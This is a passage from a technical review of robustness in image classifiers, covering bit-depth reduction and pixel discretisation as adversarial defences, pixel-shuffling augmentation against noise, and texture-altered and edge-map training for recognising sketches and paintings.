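A user who saturates ordinary photographs before classification faces a different threat, because an attacker can alter the photographs before they are saturated. The two grey levels nearest the middle, 127 and 128, differ by 1/255, but saturation at level 16 maps them to 0.25 and 0.75. Changing such a pixel by one grey level in the original photograph can therefore shift its saturated value by half the range.

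The same arithmetic explains much of the gain when the attacker acts second. At level 16 no pixel lies closer than 0.25 to the midpoint, which is about eight times the attack size. A threshold at 0.5 would therefore remove every permitted perturbation and leave the binarised image. The ordinary network trained on binarised images scored 80.3%, so with a threshold in front of it, it would score the same at level 16 with or without an attack. That is slightly better than the adversarially trained network, and it needs no adversarial training. The two scores are close, which suggests that adversarial training also produces a network that ignores differences among dark values and among bright values. An ordinary network trained at level 16 still uses those differences, which would explain why it reaches 92.9%.

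### Why the same pictures can be harder to defend

For any finite level, saturation is reversible in principle, since a program could undo it and recover the original values. The best possible clean accuracy is therefore the same for both versions. Ding and colleagues prove that this doesn't carry over to robust accuracy, and they give an example. Points are spread evenly over a cube with d dimensions, each coordinate running from 0 to 1. In one version the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½. An attack of size ε can then flip a share 2ε of the points, which is 6% for ε = 8/255. In the other version, which a reversible map produces from the first, the label depends on whether the sum of all coordinates exceeds d/2. A classifier that knows the rule makes no errors on clean points in either version. In the second, however, the attacker can flip at least

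1 − 1/(4dε²)

of the points. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the formula gives at least 91%. The attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.031 in the same direction, which moves the sum by about 96, while the sum typically lies only about 16 from its midpoint. A label that depends on a little evidence from every pixel is easy to overturn in this way.

Ding and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the results on real images and rejected both. The first was that binarised images leave the attacker a far smaller space of possible changes, since a pixel at 0 can only go up. But when they let the attacker move pixels below 0 and above 1, robust accuracy on binarised photographs fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

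The second was distance, since saturation moves pictures of different classes further apart. Ding and colleagues shrank the contrast of the binarised digits until the average distance between classes matched that of smoothed digits. The shrunken digits still had a robust accuracy of about 98.6%, against 89.6 to 91.3% for the smoothed ones. They reached no definite explanation, but the threshold arithmetic fits this experiment. The strongest shrinking multiplied contrast by 0.79, which puts the two pixel values at 0.105 and 0.895. Each is 0.395 from the midpoint, so a change of 0.3 cannot carry it across, but it can carry across the intermediate values that smoothing creates.

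In a test more relevant to distribution shift, Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened all the CIFAR-10 images with a standard exposure correction, then trained and tested again. Clean accuracy barely changed with ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with adversarial training. Robust accuracy measured on pictures from one camera setting may therefore poorly predict the same training method's robust accuracy on pictures from another.

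### Reduced bit depth as a defence

Two years before the work of Ding and colleagues, *Feature Squeezing* reduced bit depth to protect networks already trained on unaltered images. It applied the reduction only at test time, after the attack. The table gives accuracy before and after the reduction, in percent. The figures for attacked images are averages over nine to eleven kinds of attack, with 100 images for each.

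| Images | Bits per channel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99.4 → 99.3 | 13.0 → 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.8 → 94.6 | 2.3 → 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 94.8 → 93.1 | 2.3 → 44.8 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 69.7 → 69.4 | 2.8 → 30.6 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 69.7 → 68.0 | 2.8 → 52.1 |

These average gains are large for an operation that takes very little computation, but the results vary widely between attacks. On the digits, binarisation raised accuracy from 0 to 100% against one attack that makes limited changes to many pixels. It had no effect against another that changes a few pixels drastically, because a black pixel turned white stays white at any threshold. On ImageNet, using 4 bits raised accuracy to 84% against one attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, but only from 1% to 5% against the fast gradient sign method,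 which makes a cruder and larger change.

Binarisation also combined well with adversarial training on digits. The accuracy of a network trained against perturbations of 0.3 fell to 14.8% when the perturbations grew to 0.4. Binarising the inputs with a threshold raised it to 94.2%.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the bit-depth reduction, and *Feature Squeezing* does not recommend it as a defence on its own. The paper mainly proposes detecting attacks by running the network on both the original and the squeezed image, then flagging the input if the outputs differ too much. With smoothing filters added, this method caught 98% of successful attacks on digits and about 85% on photographs, with false alarms on 4 to 8% of clean images. Defences of this kind generally weakened considerably against adversaries who knew about them.

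### When discretising pixels can work

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, asked which images such a defence could protect against an attacker with full knowledge of it. They regard quantisation as sorting pixels into clusters, each with one representative value called a code. Suppose that every pixel lies within a distance r of its code and that the codes are at least Γ apart. A perturbation of size ε then cannot move any pixel to another code as long as

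r + ε < Γ/2

With codes at 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, this requires r < 0.2, the safe range from the threshold example. If pixel values fill the whole range evenly, some lie on a boundary, so no positive ε satisfies the condition.

In the median MNIST image, an attacker can change the binarised value of only about 47 of the 784 pixels. Binarisation therefore raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75% for an ordinary network, and from 92.7% to 97.3% for an adversarially trained one. For perturbations up to 0.1, Chen and colleagues checked every black-and-white image an attacker could produce and confirmed that 96.4% of test digits would keep the right label. At 0.3 they could confirm only 4.3%, mostly because there were too many possible images to check.

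Binarisation lowered robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, although its images have the same format as the MNIST digits. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 71.5% on the unaltered pictures, 66.5% with binarisation, and 70.0% after retraining on binarised pictures.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues retrained the networks on quantised images, so quantisation here is full preprocessing. The attack on the ordinary networks was weak, with ε = 2/255, while the attack on the adversarially trained ones used ε = 8/255. The exposed shares are only rough estimates because the formula used to calculate them, 2ε(K − 1), assumes that all values are equally common. All figures are percentages.

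| Bins | Exposed at 2/255 | Ordinary training: clean, attacked | Exposed at 8/255 | Adversarial training: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80.4, 46.4 | 6 | 78.4, 38.3 |
| 8 | 11 | 92.3, 28.1 | 44 | 87.2, 46.9 |
| 16 | 24 | 94.2, 13.8 | 94 | 87.7, 47.2 |
| 32 | 49 | 94.8, 6.1 | 100 | 87.6, 47.1 |
| 256 (unaltered) | – | 95.0, 4.2 | – | 87.3, 45.5 |

With ordinary training, fewer bins give more protection but sharply reduce clean accuracy. Two bins lower it by 15 points, and the network still loses 34 points under the weak attack, even though the attack should be able to change only a small share of values. Flipping a few pixels from one extreme to the other is evidently enough to mislead the network. With adversarial training, 8 to 32 bins add less than two points, and two bins make the network worse than no quantisation.

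The last column can be compared with the results of Ding and colleagues. Both groups used CIFAR-10, adversarial training and perturbations of 8/255, and their robust accuracies on unaltered photographs were similar, at 45.5% and 43.2%. With two values per channel, robust accuracy was 38.3% when the attacker perturbed the photograph before binarisation and 79.7% when the perturbation came afterwards. The networks differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 41-point gap is too large for this difference alone to explain.

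Evenly spaced bins ignore where pixel values cluster, so Chen and colleagues also derived the codes from the data, for example by picking the most common colours and keeping them well apart. This brought little improvement on photographs. The colours in CIFAR-10 form no separate clusters, and there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A few widely spaced codes represent many colours badly, while many codes lie so close together that small changes switch between them. With 300 codes, an attacker could turn the median CIFAR-10 image into about 300²⁷⁶ different quantised images, compared with roughly 2⁴⁷ for the median digit.

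Researchers still test bit-depth reduction as a low-compute defence for small devices. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) applied it and five other operations to 500 images that all their networks classified correctly before the attack. They used only the fast gradient sign method, and the attack did not take the defence into account. At the smallest perturbation, nominally about an eighth of one grey level, reduction to 4 bits per channel restored the right label for 52% of images with ResNet-50, more than any other operation. It did so for only 16% with MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones. At larger perturbations, no operation restored more than 9% with MobileNetV2. A third network, EfficientNetB0, recovered almost nothing, but the paper reports a problem with its input scaling, so those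 figures are hard to interpret.

Mukta and colleagues attribute the failure to the way compact networks filter each channel separately, and they write that nobody had tested such defences on networks of this type. But the ImageNet network in *Feature Squeezing* was a MobileNet, an earlier member of the same family. With 4-bit images, its accuracy averaged 52% over nine attacks and was 5% against the fast gradient sign method with a change of about two grey levels. The kind and size of the attack may therefore explain as much of the weak result as the network's design.

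## Shuffled pixels and recognition in noise

Unlike quantisation, shuffling moves pixels without changing their values. Crowder and Malik (2022), in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*, introduced a set of shuffles to compare people with networks. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, extended the set, and a year later they used it to train networks to recognise objects in noisy pictures.

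### What each shuffle destroys

Three settings define most of the shuffles: the block size, the probability p that a pixel moves, and whether the blocks themselves change places.

| Transformation | What moves | What it destroys | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Each pixel, with probability p, to anywhere in the image | Fine detail at low p, all structure at p = 1 | The proportions of the colours |
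| Grid shuffle | Whole square blocks | Overall layout | Texture and detail inside each block |
| Shuffle within grid cells | Pixels, with probability p, inside their own block | Fine detail | Coarse layout |
| Local structure shuffle | Pixels inside blocks, and the blocks too | Fine detail and layout | The mix of colours in each block |
| Shuffle within segments | Pixels, with probability p, inside irregular regions | Detail inside regions | Most outlines |
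| Segment displacement | Pixels, into other regions | Detail, and which colours belong where | Some region boundaries |

The irregular regions are superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so their borders tend to follow the edges of objects.

### People and networks on shuffled pictures

For each setting, Malik and colleagues trained a separate network on Imagenette, a set of ten unrelated ImageNet categories, and tested it on images shuffled in the same way, so the shuffle served as preprocessing. They also asked 32 people recruited online to name the object in shuffled pictures, and kept the answers of 30. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

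| Transformation | ResNet-50 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 100 |
| Full shuffle, p = 0.5 | 83.9 | 100 |
| Full shuffle, p = 1 | 47.5 | 12.8 |
| Grid shuffle, 20-pixel blocks | 85.0 | 33.0 |
| Within 20-pixel cells, p = 1 | 79.1 | 24.7 |
| Within 64 segments, p = 0.5 | 75.5 | 99.0 |

People did well only when outlines survived. Shuffling small blocks of the image lowered the network's accuracy by about one point, and the network was right almost half the time from colour proportions alone. Malik and colleagues conclude that people rely on contours, while networks rely on colour and texture.

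The comparison is loose because each network had trained on 9,469 images with its own transformation, while the people had eleven practice pictures. The people also saw only three pictures per setting. When half the pixels were shuffled inside cells, their accuracy was 100% for 40-pixel cells, 47% for 80-pixel cells and 99% for 160-pixel cells. This uneven pattern probably reflects which three pictures they saw. In the earlier study, Crowder and Malik were themselves the only two participants.

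A network can reach 85% accuracy on these categories when the overall shape of the object is gone, so training on shuffled pictures does not force it to learn shape.

### The training experiment on Caltech-256

Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2023), in *Extreme Image Transformations Facilitate Robust Latent Object Representations*, took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 21,657 pictures from Caltech-256, which has 256 object categories and one category of clutter. They shuffled the training pictures and added Gaussian noise to the test pictures, which changes every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. They generated the noise as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, and tested at severities 1, 3 and 5 on a scale of five.

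This noise is random, so it is a distribution shift, though the paper calls it an adversarial attack. The shuffling augmentation includes no separate unaltered pictures, although at p = 0.5 about half the pixels in each picture stay in place.

| Training pictures | Severity 1 (%) | Severity 3 (%) | Severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (baseline) | 74.53 | 47.31 | 6.73 |
| Full shuffle, p = 0.5 | 72.65 | 69.83 | 47.98 |
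| Full shuffle, p = 0.8 | 32.80 | 32.42 | 21.52 |
| Full shuffle, p = 1 | 2.70 | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| Within 14-pixel cells, p = 0.5 | 68.13 | 45.94 | 13.47 |
| Within 56-pixel cells, p = 0.5 | 72.76 | 64.51 | 39.20 |
| Within 112-pixel cells, p = 0.5 | 73.94 | 69.85 | 46.66 |

With a full shuffle at p = 0.5, accuracy falls by about 2 points in light noise but rises by 23 points at severity 3 and by 41 at severity 5. Shuffling within 112-pixel cells works about as well. With a stronger shuffle, at p = 0.8, the network loses more than half its accuracy in light noise, and at p = 1 it learns almost nothing that it can use on unshuffled pictures. Several of the failed networks score exactly 2.77%, the score they would get by assigning every picture to the same large category.

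Shuffling pixels within segments gave poor results, with accuracy in light noise between 10 and 19% at p = 0.5. This is hard to explain by lost information, because moving pixels within a region of similar colour changes the picture less than moving them across the whole of it. With eight segments, accuracy rose from 19% at p = 0.5 to 35% at p = 1. Uneven training may partly explain these results, since Malik and colleagues lacked the computing power to finish some of the segment experiments.

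### Training only the last layer

In a second version of the experiment, Malik and colleagues froze all the weights of ResNet-50 except those of the last layer, which turns the network's features into labels. All 27 variants then scored below the baseline at severities 1 and 3, where the baseline reached 70.59% and 41.25%. The full shuffle at p = 0.5, which had worked well in the first version, scored 11.40% and 21.68%. At severity 5 the baseline scored only 3.66%, and 17 of the 27 variants beat it. Shuffling within 14-pixel cells at p = 0.5 did best, at 19.46%.

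A plausible reason is that the frozen layers turn a shuffled image into features quite unlike those of an ordinary image, so the last layer learns to label features that seldom occur at test time. To benefit from the shuffling, the network has to change how its earlier layers process pixels.

EfficientNet-B0, a smaller convolutional network, gained even more from shuffling when fine-tuned. Its baseline scored 52.20%, 4.69% and 2.57% at the three noise severities. Shuffling within 112-pixel cells at p = 0.5 raised these scores to 64.87%, 67.13% and 57.74%, so it helped in light noise as well. When only the last layer was trained, the baseline scored about 2 to 3% and no variant exceeded 14%. Such a low baseline makes this part of the experiment a poor test of shuffling. Malik and colleagues suggest that training may have been too short or the dataset too small.

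### Shape or resistance to noise

Malik and colleagues believe that shuffling teaches the network the shape of objects and how to separate them from their backgrounds. Their evidence is saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the network's output. After fine-tuning on shuffled pictures, more of the marked pixels lie on the object. But the maps show only where these pixels are, not whether the network uses the outline, texture or colour there.

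A network can also attend to the right part of an image but use the wrong cue. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a network attended to a cartoon axolotl but labelled it "goldfish", apparently because of its colour.

There is a simpler explanation, which is that a partly shuffled picture is a noisy picture. Suppose that a pixel has the value x, that the picture has mean μ and variance σ², and that with probability p a value from a random place in the picture replaces x. The expected new value is

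μ + (1 − p)(x − μ)

so the original picture survives with its contrast reduced by the factor 1 − p, and the rest is noise. Averaged over the picture, the variance of the surviving part divided by the variance of the noise is

(1 − p)² / (p(2 − p))

This gives a ratio of 1/3 at p = 0.5, 1/24 at p = 0.8 and 0 at p = 1. Gaussian noise produces a ratio of 1/3 when its standard deviation is about 1.7 times that of the picture. A half-shuffled picture is therefore comparable to one in heavy noise, and the gains were indeed largest at the highest severity. Unlike Gaussian noise, shuffling adds no new colours and leaves some pixels unchanged. In both, however, neighbouring pixels are corrupted more or less independently, so a network can remove much of the damage by averaging over neighbours, without using any information about shape.

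The effect of cell size fits this account. Shuffling within a 14-pixel cell mostly swaps pixels of similar value, which adds little noise, and training on such images helped ResNet-50 only at severity 5. Larger cells mix more varied pixels, and the gain grew with cell size.

The experiment also uses three variants to separate the two explanations. One moves 112-pixel blocks, another shuffles half the pixels inside such blocks, and the third does both. The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 at severities 1, 3 and 5.

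| | Blocks in place | Blocks moved |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in place | 74.53, 47.31, 6.73 | 73.14, 44.98, 7.20 |
| Half the pixels shuffled inside blocks | 73.94, 69.85, 46.66 | 70.32, 65.50, 44.29 |

Scattering the pixels produces nearly all of the gain, whether or not the blocks also move. Moving the blocks, which breaks up the overall shape and separates the object from its background, gives no clear gain and usually lowers the score by a few points. Blocks this large still contain large parts of an object, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of local shape.

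Some networks did better with more noise. EfficientNet-B0, fine-tuned on fully shuffled pictures at p = 0.5, scored 52.34% at severity 1 and 60.02% at severity 3. It seems to have adapted to a particular amount of noise, because a network that had simply learned shape should do best where the shape is easiest to see.

Qin and colleagues tested the effect of moved blocks more directly by training a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches and relates them to one another, only on ImageNet pictures whose patches had been shuffled. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5 points, to 79.1%. On cartoons and other artistic renditions, it fell by 17 points, nearly half of the normally trained network's accuracy. Transformers trained only on pictures with shuffled, rotated or overwritten patches also chose the texture label 5 to 31 points more often when shape and texture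 indicated different labels.

They then used the damaged pictures as negative examples. An extra loss term trained the network to give every label the same probability for these pictures, which discourages it from using cues that survive the damage. With rotated patches, accuracy rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.2% on ordinary photographs, from 50.8% to 52.4% on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, and from 20.3% to 21.4% on artistic renditions. The experiments left each patch intact, so they are evidence against the claim that moving blocks teaches shape, but they did not test scattered pixels.

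A network that averages over neighbouring pixels also loses fine texture, so training on shuffled pixels may have increased its reliance on coarse structure as a side effect. Testing it on pictures with conflicting shape and texture could show whether this happened, but Malik and colleagues did not do so.

### How the noise was chosen

Malik and colleagues chose Gaussian noise for all the main tests after a pilot, because testing every combination would have taken too much computation. In the pilot, they trained the last layer of ResNet-50 on the various shuffles and tested it on fog, blur, Gaussian noise, snow and spatter. Gaussian noise gave the highest average accuracy on Caltech-256 and came a close second on ImageNet. The gains on Gaussian noise may therefore be larger than those on the other four corruptions, which would fit the general finding that augmentations help most on corruptions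 that resemble them. A later conference abstract, *Extreme Image Transformations Improve Latent Representations in Machines* (2024), also reports improvements on weather effects and other corruptions, but gives no figures.

The validation images, which determined when training stopped, also had Gaussian noise, at severity 3. Malik and colleagues point out that this cannot explain the gap between the baseline and the shuffled networks, because the baseline was validated the same way. However, the experimenters therefore knew in advance what kind of noise to expect. The obvious alternative in that case is to train on noisy images, and the experiment does not include that comparison.

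### Accuracy without noise

Every test image in the Caltech-256 experiment contained noise, and the paper reports no noise-free accuracy. ResNet-50's 2-point loss at severity 1 suggests that the loss without noise may be small, but EfficientNet-B0's rise in accuracy between severities 1 and 3 is a reason for caution.

An earlier and much milder form of shuffling did improve clean accuracy. In *PatchShuffle Regularization*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2017) shuffled pixels only within tiny patches, in a small share of the training images. Shuffling two-by-two-pixel patches in 5% of images reduced a 110-layer network's error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 6.33% to 5.66%. This was the best of thirty settings on the test images, so part of the gain may be luck, but all five patch sizes lowered the error when 5% of images were shuffled. At 30%, four of the five raised it.

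Kang and colleagues also tested whether shuffling helps when the training pictures are noisy. They turned pixels of handwritten digits black or white at random, with a probability of 50%. A network trained on clean digits misread 78.4% of these pictures, and one trained with shuffling misread 54.7%. Training on digits with the same noise lowered the error to 10.0%, and adding shuffling lowered it further to 8.4%.

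## Edge maps and altered textures for recognising drawings and other renditions

Training on shuffled pictures made networks better at recognising objects in noise, but there was little evidence that they had learned shape. A more direct way to teach shape is to keep the outlines of objects and replace or remove their surface textures. Drawings, cartoons and paintings are an obvious test of this approach.

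### Pictures that combine two objects

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the picture of a cat with elephant skin described earlier and many others whose shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, in which a network repaints one picture with the colours and surface patterns of another. The shapes came from photographs of objects on a white background. The textures came from close-ups of animal skin or fur, or from pictures of many man-made objects of the same kind side by side, such as bottles.

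Ten people and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Shape preference is then

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which ignores every answer that matches neither cue. A network that names the shape in 15 pictures, the texture in 45 and something else in 40 has a shape preference of 25%. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

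To find out whether the training pictures caused this preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Because the choice is random, the painting's colours and brush strokes cannot predict the label. Tests with a network limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels confirmed that little local evidence remained. On ordinary ImageNet, the right label was among this network's top five predictions for 70.0% of pictures, but this fell to 10.0% when it was trained and tested on repainted pictures. For an unrestricted ResNet-50, the same measure fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

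ResNet-50's shape preference rose from 22% to 81% after the model was trained on repainted pictures. The table gives its accuracy on unaltered photographs and its corruption error, which averages over 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Corruption error is measured relative to AlexNet's, which is set to 100, and lower is better.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error |
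|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Repainted pictures | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs only | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Training on repainted pictures alone lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and does not reduce the corruption error. The network handles noise better, but has higher error on zoom blur (90.9 against 79.9), JPEG compression (89.3 against 76.8) and changes in brightness (79.0 against 56.6). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that blur hurts because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network comes to rely on sharp edges. Corruption does lower this network's accuracy less relative to its clean accuracy, but its clean accuracy is much lower to begin with.

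Training on both photographs and repainted pictures works better. It lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points but reduces the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage. Further training on photographs alone raises clean accuracy slightly above that of the original network but removes more than half of the gain in robustness. The repainting may not be responsible for the higher accuracy, because this network also trained for longer and on more pictures.

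### How to make a binary edge map

An edge map removes an object's surface instead of replacing it. Geirhos and colleagues found that their four networks recognised far fewer edge maps than people did. They point out that this comparison is hard to interpret because the networks had not been trained on such images. Training networks on edge maps removes that problem.

Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2022), in *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, converted photographs into thin white lines on black. They simplified the procedure in a later paper, *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024). The simpler version has five steps:

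1. Blur the photograph slightly, so that isolated specks fade.
2. Apply the Sobel operator, which estimates how fast brightness changes at each pixel. It subtracts the three pixels on the left from the three on the right, with the middle one counting double, to get gₓ. It does the same vertically to get gᵧ. The strength of the edge is g = √(gₓ² + gᵧ²).
3. Thin the edges. A pixel keeps its value only if g is larger there than at its two neighbours in the direction in which brightness changes.
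4. Binarise with two thresholds. Otsu's method, which finds the value that best divides the edge strengths into two groups, supplies a threshold t. Pixels above 1.5t become edges and pixels below 0.5t do not. A pixel in between becomes an edge only if it is connected to one above 1.5t.
5. Delete small isolated groups of edge pixels.

This example uses the earlier row of eight pixels and assumes that every row of the picture is the same. Then gᵧ is zero, and gₓ is four times the difference between a pixel's right and left neighbours. The table omits the blur and repeats the outermost values beyond the ends of the row. Otsu's method would separate the two large edge strengths from the six small ones. Setting t = 300 does this and gives thresholds of 150 and 450.

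| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Original | 40, 58, 45, 61, 180, 214, 188, 205 |
| Edge strength | 72, 20, 12, 540, 612, 32, 36, 68 |
| After thinning | 72, 0, 0, 0, 612, 0, 0, 68 |
| After binarisation | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

A plain threshold of 128 turns the same row into four zeros and four ones, so the result still shows which side is brighter. The edge map removes that information too, so a black cat on a white wall and a white cat on a black wall can give the same picture. The two thresholds keep a faint stretch of outline if it continues a strong one, but remove faint marks inside a surface. They also keep strong texture, such as a zebra's stripes, which have as much contrast as its outline.

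No fixed threshold suits every photograph, and people draw with different amounts of detail. During training, the program therefore varies the blur strength, picks one of five methods for finding t, and adds random noise to t and both limits, so one photograph can produce anything from a few outlines to a dense mass of lines.

### Recognising sketches after training on photographs

In the 2022 experiments, Efthymiadis and colleagues started with a ResNet-101 already trained on ImageNet photographs. They trained it further on photographs of 125 kinds of object and tested it on 7,063 sketches that people had drawn using photographs as a reference. Instead of the Sobel operator, they used three edge detectors trained on 200 photographs on which people had marked the outlines. All the versions below also include small random rotations, crops and flips.

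| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 |
| Grey edges, not thinned | 5.9 |
| Grey edges, thinned | 40.2 |
| Binary edges, fixed threshold | 47.0 |
| Binary edges, varying threshold method | 47.9 |
| The same, with all three edge detectors | 49.7 |

Binarising thinned grey edges raises the score by about 7 points. Thinning matters far more, since broad grey edges gave a lower score than ordinary photographs. All of these edge maps lack most of the original texture, so removing texture cannot by itself explain the gain. The training pictures also have to look like the test pictures, which the program also reduced to thin lines. Efthymiadis and colleagues designed the transformation with this in mind, knowing that the network would have to recognise sketches.

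The trained edge detectors are not essential. The Canny detector, a classical method based on brightness gradients, reached 44.9%, about 2 points below a trained detector with a fixed threshold.

The experiments also used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. A ResNet-18 trained on the photographs recognised 32.6% of the sketches, and one trained on edge maps recognised 70.6%. Among the compared methods that did not assume the test pictures would be sketches, the best reached 58.5%.

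The absolute gain was smaller on a much larger problem, with about a million photographs in 874 categories and sketches for 393 of them. Overall accuracy rose from 5.3% to 11.3%. It rose from 3.9% to 26.0% on sketches drawn from photographs, but only from 3.9% to 5.2% on the quick drawings that made up most of the test set. Edge maps follow the contours of a real object, so they resemble careful drawings more than hasty ones.

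Before this experiment, Efthymiadis and colleagues merged categories whose members have the same shape. All 121 dog breeds in their ImageNet data became "dog", and African and Indian elephants became "elephant". An ordinary ImageNet classifier has to distinguish such categories, often by coat or colour, and an edge map removes much of the information it needs to do so.

### One network for photographs and edge maps

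The later method keeps the photographs and adds an edge map of each one to the training batch. One network classifies both, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. At test time the network can receive either the image alone or the image and its edge map. In the second case, if p and q are the probabilities it gives a label for the image and for the edge map, the combined score is

p^w · q^(1−w)

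with w = 0.75 in most experiments, which gives the image more weight. When the network receives only the image, the method is close to augmentation. Using the edge map at test time adds some preprocessing.

Efthymiadis and colleagues started with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, trained it further on the photographs in PACS, and tested it on the other three kinds of picture in that dataset. The figures are percentages.

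| Training | Test input | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Image | 54.3 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
| Photographs and grey edge maps | Image | 58.4 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| Photographs and binary edge maps | Image | 58.5 | 48.2 | 67.0 |
| Photographs and binary edge maps | Image and edge map | 59.1 | 49.5 | 68.4 |
| Photographs with many other augmentations | Image | 63.1 | 48.5 | 62.9 |
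| The same, and binary edge maps | Image and edge map | 63.6 | 50.8 | 68.5 |

When the network is given only the image at test time, training with binary edge maps raises its accuracy on sketches by 28 points. Sketches look much like edge maps, so the network could improve this much by treating sketches as edge maps, without changing how it classifies photographs. The 4-point gain on paintings is better evidence that the training changes how the network processes ordinary pictures, since paintings look quite unlike edge maps.

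Binarising the edge maps accounts for 11 of the 28 points on sketches and about 7 of the 11 on cartoons, but for almost nothing on paintings. Binarising removes the faint traces of texture that remain in grey edge maps, and removing them matters most when the test pictures have little texture.

Training a single network on both photographs and edge maps also works better than training a separate network on each and combining their predictions. In experiments by Efthymiadis and colleagues, the single network reached an average accuracy of 59.0%, compared with 53.3% for the two separate networks combined.

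A broad set of 76 other augmentations did about as well on average as the edge maps (58.2% against 57.9%). Adding the edge maps to this set, in training and at test, raised the average to 61.0%. The set already included edge detectors, so the comparison probably understates what edges contribute. On paintings, the other augmentations helped about twice as much as the edge maps did.

On a larger collection with 126 categories, the edge maps and the other augmentations together also raised ResNet-18's accuracy on sketches, from 38.4% to 57.5%. The gain was only about 5 points on clip art and paintings.

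### When the test images are photographs

Removing texture should help less when the new images are also photographs. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Efthymiadis and colleagues trained on one setting and tested on the other five. Edge maps raised accuracy by 2.2 points, from 23.8%, compared with an average gain of over 15 points on PACS. The contrast is large, although the experiments differ in other ways, including that the NICO++ network was not pretrained on ImageNet.

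*The Many Faces of Robustness* found a similar limit. Augmentation helped on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects, but it did not help when photographs came from different places. A shop in another country may differ in its architecture, signs and goods. Training a network to ignore texture does not teach it what such a shop looks like.

Edge maps did improve tumour detection on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images whose test set comes from hospitals that supplied no training data. A network trained with edge maps and tested on the image alone reached 93.6% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 86.4% in an earlier publication and 78.7% in a run by Efthymiadis and colleagues. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and edge maps discard the colour of the stain, which may explain the gain. If so, medical networks' reliance on colour, which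 Burgert and colleagues found, is a weakness when the images come from a new hospital.

Accuracy on photographs from the training source did not reflect these differences. On PACS, many versions of the method scored near the top on such photographs, and seven versions of a vision transformer tied exactly. For a set of ResNet-18 variants, Efthymiadis and colleagues report in their supplement a rank correlation of −0.44 between this accuracy and accuracy on the other kinds of picture. Choosing a method by its accuracy on training-source photographs would therefore tend to select one that is less accurate on the other kinds.

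They propose validating on altered photographs instead. Their program applies alterations from ten groups, such as blur, weather and colour changes, and uses different groups for training and validation. With one random alteration per photograph, the correlation rose to 0.80. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, the full procedure chose methods that averaged more than 98% of the best accuracy achievable by choosing on the test results. One of the ten groups is an edge detector, which may give networks trained on edge maps a small advantage in selection.

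### Edges laid over other photographs

A network trained in this way could still learn separate rules for edge maps and photographs. Tripathi, Singh and colleagues, in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, made this harder by mixing each edge map with real texture from another picture. They took an edge map s of one photograph, cut another photograph into patches, shuffled these to get t, and computed

λt + (1 − λ)s

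The mixture gets the label of the edge map, which is greyscale rather than binary. The random weight λ averages 0.8, so the edges are faint and the misleading texture is strong. Shuffling breaks the outline of the second object but leaves many short edges, which the network has to tell apart from the outline in the edge map.

Each training batch is half these mixtures and half ordinary photographs, and the photographs count more in the loss. Test images are unaltered. The comparison includes shape-texture debiased training, an earlier method that swaps textures between objects and trains the network to name the sources of both the shape and the texture. ViT-S is a small vision transformer. The last column uses the same error scale as before.

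| Network and training | Clean (%) | Renditions (%) | Sketches (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.4 | 36.2 | 23.5 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-50, swapped textures | 76.9 | 40.8 | 28.3 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50, edges over patches | 77.1 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 58.5 |
| ViT-S, ordinary | 74.6 | 36.1 | 33.2 | 55.1 |
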